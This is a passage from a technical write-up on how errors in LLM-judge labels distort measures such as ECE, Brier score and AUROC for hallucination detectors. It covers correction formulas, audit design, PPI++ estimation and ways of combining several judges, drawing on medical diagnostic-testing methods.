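In the second row, a researcher with only the human labels would see ECE fall by more than four fifths when it had actually doubled. The noise-corrected ECE shows the rise without using the original labels. It is less accurate elsewhere. After Platt scaling with corrected labels, it gave 0.0036, while the ECE against the original labels was 0.0064.

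None of these experiments scored a language model's answers, and there appears to be no direct test of noise-corrected ECE on a hallucination detector. The nearest evidence is from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which applied a similar correction to the rewards used to train language models on math problems. One of its automatic graders accepted an estimated 2% of wrong solutions and rejected 39% of right ones. With the correction, a small Qwen model improved by more than two points. The correction can therefore help with a real model's mistakes, but the experiment did not measure calibration.

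Another option is to avoid the judge by using tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, as *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) did. In that paper, binned recalibration lowered the ECE of the uncertainty scores but made their AUROC worse. Binning gives all answers in a bin the same score, which discards some of the ranking, so researchers should report both ECE and AUROC after recalibrating, even with perfect labels.

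### Simpler corrections

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives an earlier correction for classifiers that choose among k classes. It assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being replaced by a random wrong one. In each group of predictions with similar confidence, the researcher measures accuracy against the noisy labels and computes:

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy − ε/(k − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(k − 1))

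With two classes, this is the corrected-label formula for a judge whose false-positive and false-negative rates are both ε. Penso used it to choose the temperature for several medical image classifiers after corrupting 20% of the labels. One skin-lesion classifier began with a calibration error of 3.5%. Ordinary temperature scaling on the noisy labels raised the error to 18.8%, because the wrong labels made the network look less accurate, and so more overconfident, than it was. The corrected version gave 3.0%, and scaling with clean labels gave 2.0%.

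The equal-rates version is unreliable when a judge makes one kind of error much more often than the other. GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt mislabelled 43% of the 900 hand-labelled answers, nearly always by flagging correct answers as hallucinated. If its errors did not depend on the detector's score, it would flag about 79% of the answers in a group where 10% were hallucinated, and the equal-rates formula would estimate the true rate at about 250%. Penso also gives a general version that allows a different error rate for each class and would recover the 10%.

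Even the right correction formula can make calibration worse if the label error rates are wrong. Penso tried estimating these rates during training, without clean labels, on a chest X-ray dataset in which over 60% of images had no finding. Hallucination test sets are often just as unbalanced. With 5% of labels corrupted, calibration error was 5.9% after ordinary temperature scaling, 12.8% after the corrected version with estimated rates, and 4.3% after the corrected version with the true rates.

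*LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to examples whose labels contradict the model's own score, so it doesn't need to estimate label error rates. It was designed for tabular data, to repair standard recalibration methods that had become unreliable with noisy labels. The weighting is risky for hallucination detectors because a detector's scores also contradict the labels when it is confidently wrong, and down-weighting those answers weakens the evidence of its errors.

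### Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the label, so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and the ability to separate good answers from bad ones. Judge errors can reverse its ranking of detectors too. With the true rates spread evenly, detector A has a true Brier score of 0.167 and detector B 0.173. With the judge's labels, A scores 0.208 and B 0.203, so B appears better.

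Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct the Brier score and related measures when the error rates are known. When a label y is 0 or 1, (z − y)² equals z² + (1 − 2z) × y. Putting the corrected label in place of y gives a score for each answer:

corrected Brier score = z² + (1 − 2z) × corrected label

On average this equals the true Brier score, so A is ahead again. It is safer than noise-corrected ECE for comparing two detectors' stated probabilities because it uses no groups or absolute values, which avoids ECE's grouping error and upward bias.

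### Holding back risky answers

Many companies care less about exact probabilities than about how many hallucinations remain after they hold back risky answers, a practice called selective prediction. The flagged-rate formula applies to any group of answers chosen by score, so with the judge in the running example, the apparent hallucination rate among released answers is 0.15 + 0.75 × the true rate. This rate cannot fall below 15% on average, even if the company releases only correct answers, so a company that wanted at most 5% would conclude that no threshold was strict enough.

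*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) proposes a method that splits a model's description of an image into separate claims and removes those with a poor score. The method uses 400 labelled images to choose a score threshold that keeps the rate of false claims under a limit.

Wrong labels could make this threshold far too strict. With a limit of 10% and a safety margin of 5.4 points, the measured rate of false claims has to stay below 4.6%, where an empty description counts as 0% false. Suppose a judge gets 15% of the labels wrong at random. Even if every claim were true, about 15% would be labeled false, and at least 69% of the descriptions would have to be emptied to bring the average down to 4.6%. A judge that mostly missed false claims would instead make the threshold let too many through.

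Some studies summarise all thresholds in one number. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends plotting the share of all answers that are both released and wrong against the share released, and taking the area under the curve. Lower is better, and the area follows directly from AUROC and the hallucination rate r:

area = r/2 − r(1 − r) × (AUROC − 0.5)

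The first term is the area for random scores, and the second is the detector's improvement on it. Label errors that are independent of the detector's scores replace r in the first term with the share of answers the judge flags, and multiply the second term by J. At a 40% hallucination rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 has a true area of 0.128 and an apparent area of 0.171. At a 10% rate, the true area is 0.023 and the apparent area is 0.092, so the detector looks four times as bad as it is. On average, these errors don't change the ranking of detectors tested on the same answers.

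An older version of the curve divides the number of wrong answers released by the total number released, which gives too much weight to mistakes among the answers that look safest. If the judge wrongly marks the answer with the lowest risk score as incorrect, the curve starts at an error rate of 100%.

### When the judge's error rates change with the score

All these corrections assume that one pair of error rates applies to every answer. That assumption fails whenever both the label errors and the detector's scores depend on answer length. In the earlier length example, the only label errors are flags on 40% of the long correct answers, so the label source's overall false-positive rate is 0.20 and its J is 0.80.

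A detector that gives long answers a risk of 0.41 and short ones 0.39 is almost perfectly calibrated, but the average error rates produce this result:

| | Long answers | Short answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Flagged rate | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Corrected with average error rates | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Corrected separately by length | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

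The standard correction makes the estimate worse. It lowers the estimated hallucination rate too little for the long answers and too much for the short ones, but the two corrected rates average 0.40, so the overall rate looks right. Recalibrating the detector to these corrected labels would raise its true ECE to 0.15, compared with 0.12 for recalibrating to the raw labels.

Using separate error rates for long and short answers solves the problem here, because within each group the errors are unrelated to the score. In practice, the researcher must know which feature causes the errors and have enough hand-checked answers of each kind. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats error rates that vary with the input as a problem for future work.

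Some violations are less damaging. The correction worked well on CIFAR-10N, even though its annotators made more mistakes on some kinds of image than others. The damage depends on whether the features that mislead the judge also affect the detector's score. If length misleads the judge but is unrelated to the detector's scores among answers of the same true class, the judge's average error rates hold at every score. The same labels can therefore be safe to correct for one detector but not for another.

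## Auditing a sample by hand and correcting the result

The corrections for ECE and the Brier score require the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a correction for AUROC requires the judge's PPV and NPV. The most direct way to find these figures is to audit a sample of the answers by labeling them by hand and comparing those labels with the judge's. Most research groups can audit a few hundred answers, but a poorly chosen sample can give badly wrong error rates.

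### Running an audit

1. Choose answers at random. The researcher can also divide the answers into groups and choose at random within each, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection above zero.
2. Show the auditors the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but hide the judge's label and the detector's score.
3. Have two people label each answer independently, using the intended definition of a hallucination. Report how often they agree, and ask a third person to settle the disagreements.
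4. Estimate the judge's error rates from the settled labels.
5. Use those rates to correct the hallucination rate, the AUROC or whatever else the study reports.
6. Repeat the whole calculation on many resampled versions of the data, so that the final margin of error includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Auditors who can see the judge's label may defer to it. If they accepted every label, the judge's estimated PPV and NPV would both be 1, and the correction would leave a measured AUROC of 0.718 unchanged.

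Random selection lets auditors use the answers they check to estimate the hallucination rate of the whole set. Suppose they check 200 of 1,000 answers and find 80 hallucinations. Without random selection, the overall rate could be anything from 8% to 88%, because the other 800 answers could all be correct or all be hallucinated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this kind. If the 200 are a random sample, the likely range narrows to about 33% to 47%.

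Choi and colleagues also tested how to divide an audit's labels among groups. They took GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where its true accuracy was 80.54%, and grouped them by the model's stated confidence. They then simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. When every group received the same number of labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. When each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers, the error was 2.46 points. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal shares were worse than no grouping at all. This is because most answers had high confidence, while equal shares put most of the labels in small groups.

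The model's confidence does not have to be accurate for this to work, because it is used only to sort the answers.

### Verification bias

Auditing only the suspicious answers distorts the evaluation, even though most of the others are probably fine. The same problem arises in medical research, because doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. It is called verification bias, and Choi and colleagues trace its analysis to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

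In the worked example, the judge flags 450 of 1,000 answers and passes 550. Suppose auditors check every flagged answer but only a random tenth of the passed ones:

| Audited answers | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge (all 450) | 360 | 90 |
| Passed by the judge (55 of 550) | 4 | 51 |

A direct count gives the judge a sensitivity of 360/364 = 0.99 and a specificity of 51/141 = 0.36, but the true values are 0.90 and 0.85. The audit included all 90 of the judge's false alarms but only a tenth of the hallucinations the judge missed.

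Weighting each answer by one divided by its chance of selection corrects this. Each audited answer that the judge passed counts as ten, which turns the second row into 40 and 510 and restores the true sensitivity and specificity. PPV and NPV are right even without weights (360/450 = 0.80 and 51/55 = 0.927), because the selection depended only on the judge's label. They would also be wrong if the auditors had favoured answers with high detector scores and the researcher ignored this.

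Weights cannot correct an audit that gives some kinds of answer no chance of selection. Suppose auditors check only the answers on which the judge and a detector disagree. If the detector catches 70% of hallucinations and passes 80% of correct answers, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's, there are 310 disagreements. The judge is right on 210 of them (68%), compared with 87% of all answers. Adding a random sample of the answers on which the two agree solves the problem.

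### Correcting rates

The simplest correction recovers the hallucination rate from the share of answers that the judge flags. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, and it amounts to applying the earlier flagged-rate correction to the whole test set:

hallucination rate = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / J

For the worked example, this gives (0.45 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.40.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for LLM judges and provide a confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments for limited data, its standard error is:

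√[q(1 − q)/n + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m_H + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m_C] / J

Here q is the share flagged among n judged answers, r is the hallucination rate, and m_H and m_C are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in a separate audit. Adding judge labels shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 judged answers and an audit of 80 hallucinated and 120 correct ones, the standard error is 0.038. In simulations with audits of 200, Lee and colleagues found that their 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval that treated the judge's labels as correct almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

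The same correction applies to a detector's sensitivity and specificity at a chosen threshold. Suppose the detector gives 400 answers a high score, and the judge flags 270 of those and 180 of the other 600. If the judge's labels are treated as correct, the detector's sensitivity is 270/450 = 0.60 and its specificity is 420/550 = 0.76. The judge flagged 67.5% of the high-scoring answers, which the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects to a true rate of 70%, or 280 hallucinations. The formula corrects the 30% flagged among the low-scoring answers to 20%, or 120 hallucinations. The detector therefore gave high scores to 280 of 400 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 0.70, and low scores to 480 of 600 correct answers, a specificity of 0.80.

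Staquet and colleagues combined these steps into a single formula:

sensitivity = (high-scoring answers × judge's specificity − high-scoring answers the judge passed) / (answers flagged − all answers × (1 − judge's specificity))

The example gives (400 × 0.85 − 130)/(450 − 1,000 × 0.15) = 210/300 = 0.70.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared the Staquet method with two others. The Gart and Buck method is algebraically the same as Staquet's. The other method, which the paper attributes to Brenner, did much worse in simulations. On real data about precancerous lesions, a cell test had an uncorrected sensitivity of 0.65. The Staquet method raised it to 0.89, but the Brenner method lowered it to 0.50.

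Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, explains that the comparison may have used Brenner's equations the wrong way round, since they calculate apparent sensitivity from true sensitivity. The formula printed in the comparison supports this explanation, because it adds errors to the figures instead of removing them. In the example above, it would lower the detector's apparent sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.54, further from the true 0.70. The comparison is therefore poor evidence against Brenner's equations, although it shows that the Staquet method works when its assumptions hold.

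One of those assumptions is that the target condition is neither very rare nor very common. At prevalences below 10% or above 90%, the Staquet method sometimes gave impossible values, and at 1% the average estimated sensitivity was about five trillion. This happens because the method's denominator can be near zero or negative. Suppose the example judge labels 200 answers, of which 2% are hallucinated. It should flag about 33 of them, but in roughly three test sets out of ten it will flag 30 or fewer by chance. With 30 flags the denominator is zero, and with fewer than 30 the estimated number of hallucinations is negative.

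The method also assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors within each true class, and it failed in the simulations when those errors were correlated. In one scenario, the index test had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, the reference standard had 0.90 for both, and their results had a covariance of 0.05 within each class. At a prevalence of 30%, the index test's uncorrected sensitivity would be 0.82, close to the true 0.80, but its corrected sensitivity would be an impossible 1.01.

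### Correcting AUROC

Label errors that are independent of the detector's scores multiply its lead over 0.5 by PPV + NPV − 1, so the correction divides by the same factor:

corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the worked example, the corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.218/0.727 = 0.80, which matches the true value. Jain and colleagues give an equivalent formula and a longer method that corrects the ROC curve at every threshold and then measures the area under it.

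The corrected AUROC has two sources of uncertainty. With 1,000 answers, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.016, which rises to 0.023 after dividing by 0.727. The estimates of PPV and NPV are also uncertain, because a random audit of 200 answers includes only about 90 that the judge flagged and 110 that it passed. This contributes a standard error of 0.020. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 0.030. If the audited answers are among the 1,000, the errors partly cancel and the combined standard error is closer to 0.027.

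Computing AUROC from the 200 human labels alone gives a standard error of about 0.033, so the judge's 1,000 labels add little precision.

When hallucinations are rare, using the noisy labels can be worse than ignoring them. At a 10% hallucination rate, the corrected AUROC has a standard error between 0.07 and 0.08, compared with 0.061 for the human labels alone. The correction divides by a factor of only 0.387, which more than doubles any error in the measured AUROC, and a random audit of 200 answers includes only about 45 flagged ones from which to estimate the PPV.

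### Reusing error rates on another test set

Audits take a lot of work, so researchers may want to reuse one on a new test set. Suppose they audit the set with a 40% hallucination rate, then test the same detector on a set with a 10% rate, where its measured AUROC is 0.616. Dividing the amount above 0.5 by the first set's factor of 0.727, then adding 0.5 back, gives a corrected AUROC of 0.66, far below the true 0.80.

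Reusing the PPV and NPV is a mistake because they change with the hallucination rate. The researcher can reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity if they are the same on both sets. The judge flags 22.5% of the new answers, which gives a hallucination rate of 10% under the Rogan-Gladen formula. At that rate, the factor is 0.387 and the corrected AUROC is 0.80.

Lee and colleagues make the same distinction for methods that estimate a model's accuracy. In their simulation, true accuracy was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the audited set. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. One of the biased methods subtracts the gap between the judge's labels and the human labels in the audited set. With the example judge, 45% of audited answers would be flagged and 40% would be hallucinated, so this method would subtract 5 points. On the new set, where the judge flags 22.5%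 of answers, it would estimate a hallucination rate of 17.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also change between test sets, as GPT-5-mini's did between Llama-3-8B's answers and Mistral-7B's. In the earlier example, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 on Mistral-7B's answers had a measured AUROC of 0.689. Correcting that figure with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on Llama-3-8B's answers would raise it only to 0.76.

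Comparisons between models are especially easy to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When the Rogan-Gladen correction used one shared set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimates put Gemma 3 12B behind by 33 points and 22 points, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B respectively as the judges. Both 95% intervals for the difference lay entirely below zero, so the results looked conclusive.

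The raw judge labels also favoured Qwen, but by only 12 or 13 points, so the correction made the error worse. Both judges were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, before sharing an audit.

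A shared correction can create a false gap between models even when the difference in J is small. On the math questions, the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. After the shared correction, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 9 points lower than the other model's with one judge and 6 points lower with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

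Two detectors tested on the same answers with the same labels can share one audit, but comparing one detector across two language models requires auditing each model's answers.

Some studies check their judge on text quite unlike the answers it labels. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini to label answers to trivia, reading-comprehension, search and biomedical questions. They considered hand-labelling those answers at the required scale infeasible, so they checked the judge against the human labels that come with TruthfulQA:

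| | Humans: incorrect | Humans: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| Judge: correct | 4 | 897 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of these answers, with a sensitivity of 0.995 and a specificity of 0.915. Those rates are hard to reconcile with its labels for Llama-3.3-70B's answers to TriviaQA, where it marked 406 of 5,362 (7.6%) as hallucinated. A judge with a specificity of 0.915 would flag 8.5% of answers even if every one were correct, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the hallucination rate is slightly below zero. Allowing for sampling error in the 83 false alarms raises the estimate to about 1% at most, which seems too low for trivia questions answered from memory. The judge probably has a lower false-alarm rate on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA.

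The check also left out some of the hardest answers. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 TruthfulQA answers and dropped 147 that the judge first labeled hallucinated and then, on a second look, factual. In their test sets, the same rule removed about 3% of the TriviaQA answers but between 18% and 25% of the SQuAD answers. The 95.3% was therefore measured on a different mix of answers from those used to test the detectors. Auditing 200 random answers from each test set would have been more informative than auditing 1,853 from TruthfulQA.

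### When label errors depend on the detector's scores

Inverting the AUROC formula can make the estimate less accurate when label errors are related to the detector's scores. In the earlier example of a length-only detector, the true AUROC was 0.50 and the measured one was 0.62. The label source had a PPV of 0.77 and an NPV of 1, so the correction would raise the AUROC to 0.66. The correction divides the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a factor below 1, so it always increases that distance, even when label errors have already made the AUROC too high.

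The safest alternative is to compute AUROC from the human labels alone, which requires no assumption about the judge. If some answers had a higher chance of selection than others, each pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer counts in proportion to the product of their weights:

weighted AUROC = Σ w_i w_j × [1 if s_i > s_j, ½ if tied] / Σ w_i w_j

The sums run over every audited hallucination i and every audited correct answer j, and each weight w is one divided by the answer's chance of selection.

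The judge can still help by finding hallucinations for people to check. At a 10% hallucination rate, a random audit of 200 answers contains only about 20 hallucinations, while an audit of 100 flagged and 100 passed answers contains about 41. With the example judge and errors unrelated to the detector's scores, this reduces the standard error of the AUROC from 0.061 to about 0.047. Equal shares work well here because the flagged group is small but contains most of the hallucinations. The weights still matter, because the judge missed only one or two of the audited hallucinations, and each of those counts more than three times as much as a flagged one.

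Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines both sets of labels. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Fiedler tested a version called PPI++, which for the hallucination rate is:

estimate = audited hallucination rate + λ × (share flagged in the test set − share flagged in the audit)

Suppose auditors find that 42% of 200 answers are hallucinated. The judge flagged 47% of those 200 but only 45% of the whole test set, so the audit sample probably has a slightly higher share of hallucinations than the test set. With λ = 0.727, the corrected estimate is 0.42 + 0.727 × (0.45 − 0.47) = 0.405. A biased judge doesn't bias this estimate, because its bias is on average the same in a random audit as in the whole test set and cancels in the subtraction.

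The parameter λ sets how much weight the judge receives. According to Fiedler, the estimate is most precise when λ is close to J × r(1 − r)/(q(1 − q)), which equals PPV + NPV − 1. For a useless judge, this value is 0 and the estimate relies entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J instead, so its estimate becomes very unstable as the judge gets worse.

Fiedler's experiments cover accuracy, not AUROC, but the same construction works:

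estimate = AUROC from human labels + λ × (AUROC from judge labels on all answers − AUROC from judge labels on audited answers)

Suppose the audited answers give an AUROC of 0.82 with the human labels and 0.75 with the judge's, and the judge's labels give 0.718 on the whole test set. With λ = 0.55, the estimate is 0.82 + 0.55 × (0.718 − 0.75) = 0.80. The two judge-based figures differ only because of which answers were audited, so the method remains valid in large samples even if the judge's errors depend on the detector's scores. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, 0.55 is roughly the best λ for the worked example, and the standard error is about a sixth lower than with the human labels alone. The method is then about as precise as inverting the formula and needs a weaker assumption.

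PPI++ still requires a random or correctly weighted audit of the same model's answers. Fiedler shows that if the audit comes from another model, λ has to equal 1/J to avoid bias, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Auditing each model separately did not fully solve the problem either. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference.

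### How many human labels a judge can save

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than using the same human labels to measure accuracy directly. They assumed unlimited judge labels, which favours the Rogan-Gladen estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for that estimate to be more precise. When both are 0.90, it is more precise only if the hallucination rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

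Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison with eight models that judged one another's answers. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairings would reduce the number of human labels needed. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, would reduce it by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using its labels would require four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could be highly accurate without being good at detecting errors. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no pairing reduced the number of human labels needed.

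The judge also costs money to run. For the six useful pairings, it would reduce the total cost only if a human label cost more than about $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pairing. These break-even prices favor the judge because they assume the researcher can choose the best mix of correct and incorrect answers for the audit without first paying to find out which answers are correct.

These discouraging results apply to the Rogan-Gladen method. In the worked example, with 200 audited answers and 1,000 separate judged ones, the estimated hallucination rate has a standard error of 0.035 from the human labels alone, 0.038 with Rogan-Gladen and 0.026 with PPI++. The judge helps here only if the method also uses the hallucination rate found in the audit. With very few human labels, the error in estimating λ can cancel much of the gain.

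*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to reduce random error in the estimate. The method finds the hallucination rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate that best fit the human and judge labels, but it restricts the judge's two rates to plausible ranges. For example, if the judge caught 72 of 80 audited hallucinations, its sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 0.85 and 0.93. The restriction introduces some bias when either of the judge's true rates is outside its range. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not group the answers. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

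Some users only need to know whether the hallucination rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the share of answers the judge would flag at that rate, then subtracts a safety margin. With the example judge, a hallucination rate of 10% corresponds to 22.5% of answers flagged. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 judged answers and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving a model. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the model would pass with fewer than 20.3% of its answers flagged, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of 7.1%. If those error rates come from an audit of 80 hallucinated and 120 correct answers, the cutoff drops to 17.2% flagged, or a hallucination rate of 2.9%. The uncertainty in the audit would make the test reject many models well within the 10% limit.

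Feng and colleagues say they control wrongful approvals with a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. With a small audit, the true risk could therefore exceed 5%. In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually approved more of the models that should have passed.

### When the auditors are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but auditors make mistakes too. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 271 of 300 answers, about as often as two people would if each were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated.

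Suppose auditors with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 check the judge in the worked example, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's and to the detector's scores. Because they will sometimes mark the judge wrong when it was right, its PPV will appear to be 0.77 on average instead of 0.80, and its NPV 0.885 instead of 0.927. The factor drops from 0.727 to 0.655, and the corrected AUROC rises to 0.83, above the true 0.80. An AUROC computed from the same auditors' labels alone would be too low, at about 0.77. Auditors' mistakes, as well as chance, can therefore cause a gap between the two figures.

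Under these conditions, the apparent factor equals the true factor multiplied by the auditors' J, which is 0.90 here. A researcher who knows this J can multiply the corrected lead of 0.333 by 0.90 to get 0.30, which restores the AUROC to 0.80. Choi and colleagues derive a similar correction for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Their correction also requires that the judge and the auditors make unrelated mistakes.

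If the auditors tend to make the same mistakes as the judge, the judge looks more accurate than it is and the correction is too small. This could happen because the auditors saw the judge's labels, or because the same ambiguous answers mislead both.

Estimating the auditors' error rates requires better labels for some of the audited answers, for example from experts who discuss each case. Additional ordinary audit labels cannot replace these, because they would have the same bias. Choi and colleagues point out that when the auditors' reliability is unknown, one label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy. The researcher then needs repeated labels or further assumptions.

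## Combining several judges into one label

A researcher may prefer to run three LLM judges instead of auditing 200 answers by hand. If the judges make different mistakes, two of them can outvote the third when it is wrong. How much this improves the labels depends on the rule that combines the verdicts and on how often the judges are wrong about the same answer.

### Composite reference standards

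Medical researchers call a label built from several imperfect tests a composite reference standard. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, formalised the idea using chlamydia testing as an example. The usual reference test was cell culture, which almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. Alonzo and Pepe therefore proposed counting a patient as infected if either culture or another reference test, such as PCR, is positive.

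The rule for combining the judges' labels has to be fixed, and it must not use the output of the detector being evaluated. Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, reserve the term "composite reference standard" for studies that plan to give every patient the same component tests and combine the results in the same way. They advise choosing the rule before the study begins, so that the results cannot influence it. In hallucination detection, the judges are the component tests.

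### Three rules for three judges

Suppose three judges each have the error rates of the judge in the worked example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.85) and make independent mistakes within each true class. A researcher can count an answer as hallucinated if any judge flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. Under the any-flag rule, a hallucination is missed only if all three judges miss it, so the sensitivity is 1 − 0.10³ = 0.999. But a correct answer is labeled correct only if all three judges label it correct, so the specificity is 0.85³ = 0.614. Under the majority rule, the sensitivity is 0.90³ + 3 × 0.90² × 0.10 = 0.972.

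For a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80, the last three columns show the observed AUROC at three hallucination rates, assuming the judges' errors are unrelated to the detector's scores.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC at 10% | AUROC at 40% | AUROC at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.616 | 0.718 | 0.692 |
| Any flag | 0.999 | 0.614 | 0.567 | 0.690 | 0.772 |
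| Majority | 0.972 | 0.939 | 0.691 | 0.768 | 0.763 |
| All flag | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.643 |

At a 40% hallucination rate, a majority vote recovers more than half of the AUROC lost to one judge's mistakes. Applying the any-flag rule to three judges does worse than using a single judge. With five judges, the AUROC would fall further, to 0.664, because each new judge adds false alarms when there are almost no missed hallucinations left to find.

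Medical statisticians have made the same criticism of the any-positive rule. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the rule is guaranteed to improve on one imperfect test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's. The rule looked reasonable for chlamydia because culture has nearly perfect specificity, but LLM judges with a specificity of 0.85 are not close to that.

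Dendukuri and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, add that results based on a composite vary with prevalence, so they may not be comparable between studies. In the table, the all-flag rule is the best of the four at a 10% hallucination rate and the worst at 80%. Majority voting is the safest choice when the rate is unknown, but even with it, a detector's AUROC would rise from 0.691 on a test set with a 10% rate to 0.768 on one with a 40% rate.

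Combining judges can also change what counts as a hallucination. Suppose one judge perfectly labels faithfulness to the reference and another perfectly labels factual correctness. If the references are accurate, every answer flagged as incorrect is also flagged as unfaithful, so the any-flag rule reproduces the faithfulness labels and the all-flag rule reproduces the correctness labels. A researcher who mixes prompts for variety may therefore choose a definition of hallucination without noticing.

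Label errors that depend on the detector's scores cause more trouble. In the earlier length example, the label source wrongly flagged 40% of long correct answers, which gave a detector that measured only length an AUROC of 0.62 instead of 0.50. Suppose three judges each independently make this same 40% error on long correct answers and make no other mistakes. The length detector's AUROC is then 0.61 with a majority vote, 0.75 with the any-flag rule and 0.52 with the all-flag rule. The vote hardly helps because, even with independent mistakes, at least two of the three judges often wrongly flag the same long correct answer.

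### Re-checking only the disagreements

Using a strong judge only where the detector and a cheaper judge disagree saves money compared with running every judge on every answer. Medical laboratories do something similar, called discrepant analysis, when they compare a new test with a reference test and send only the conflicting samples to a third test.

Alonzo and Pepe show the effect with data from 324 patients tested for chlamydia. The new test, an enzyme immunoassay, found 20 of the 23 infections that culture had detected, a sensitivity of 0.870. When PCR was used to decide the ten cases where the two tests disagreed, the new test had found 24 of 26 infections, and its sensitivity rose to 0.923. But PCR also detected infections in two of the 294 patients who had tested negative on both earlier tests. The composite of culture and PCR includes those two patients, and with it the new test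 found 24 of 29 infections, a sensitivity of 0.828.

Discrepant analysis cannot find infections that both tests missed, and even a few of these can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294 patients instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 0.667. Re-checking only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, so the new test's apparent sensitivity and specificity cannot fall.

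At the earlier threshold, detector A catches 70% of hallucinations, passes 80% of correct answers, and disagrees with the judge on 310 of the 1,000 answers. Suppose a stronger judge labels all 310 perfectly. The remaining label errors are 12 hallucinations that A and the first judge both missed and 18 correct answers that they both flagged. All 30 count in A's favour because A agrees with the wrong label. The table also includes detector B, which is exactly as accurate as A but makes independent mistakes. The stronger judge re-checks only the answers on which A and the first judge disagree.

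| | True value | First judge's labels | After re-checking A's conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
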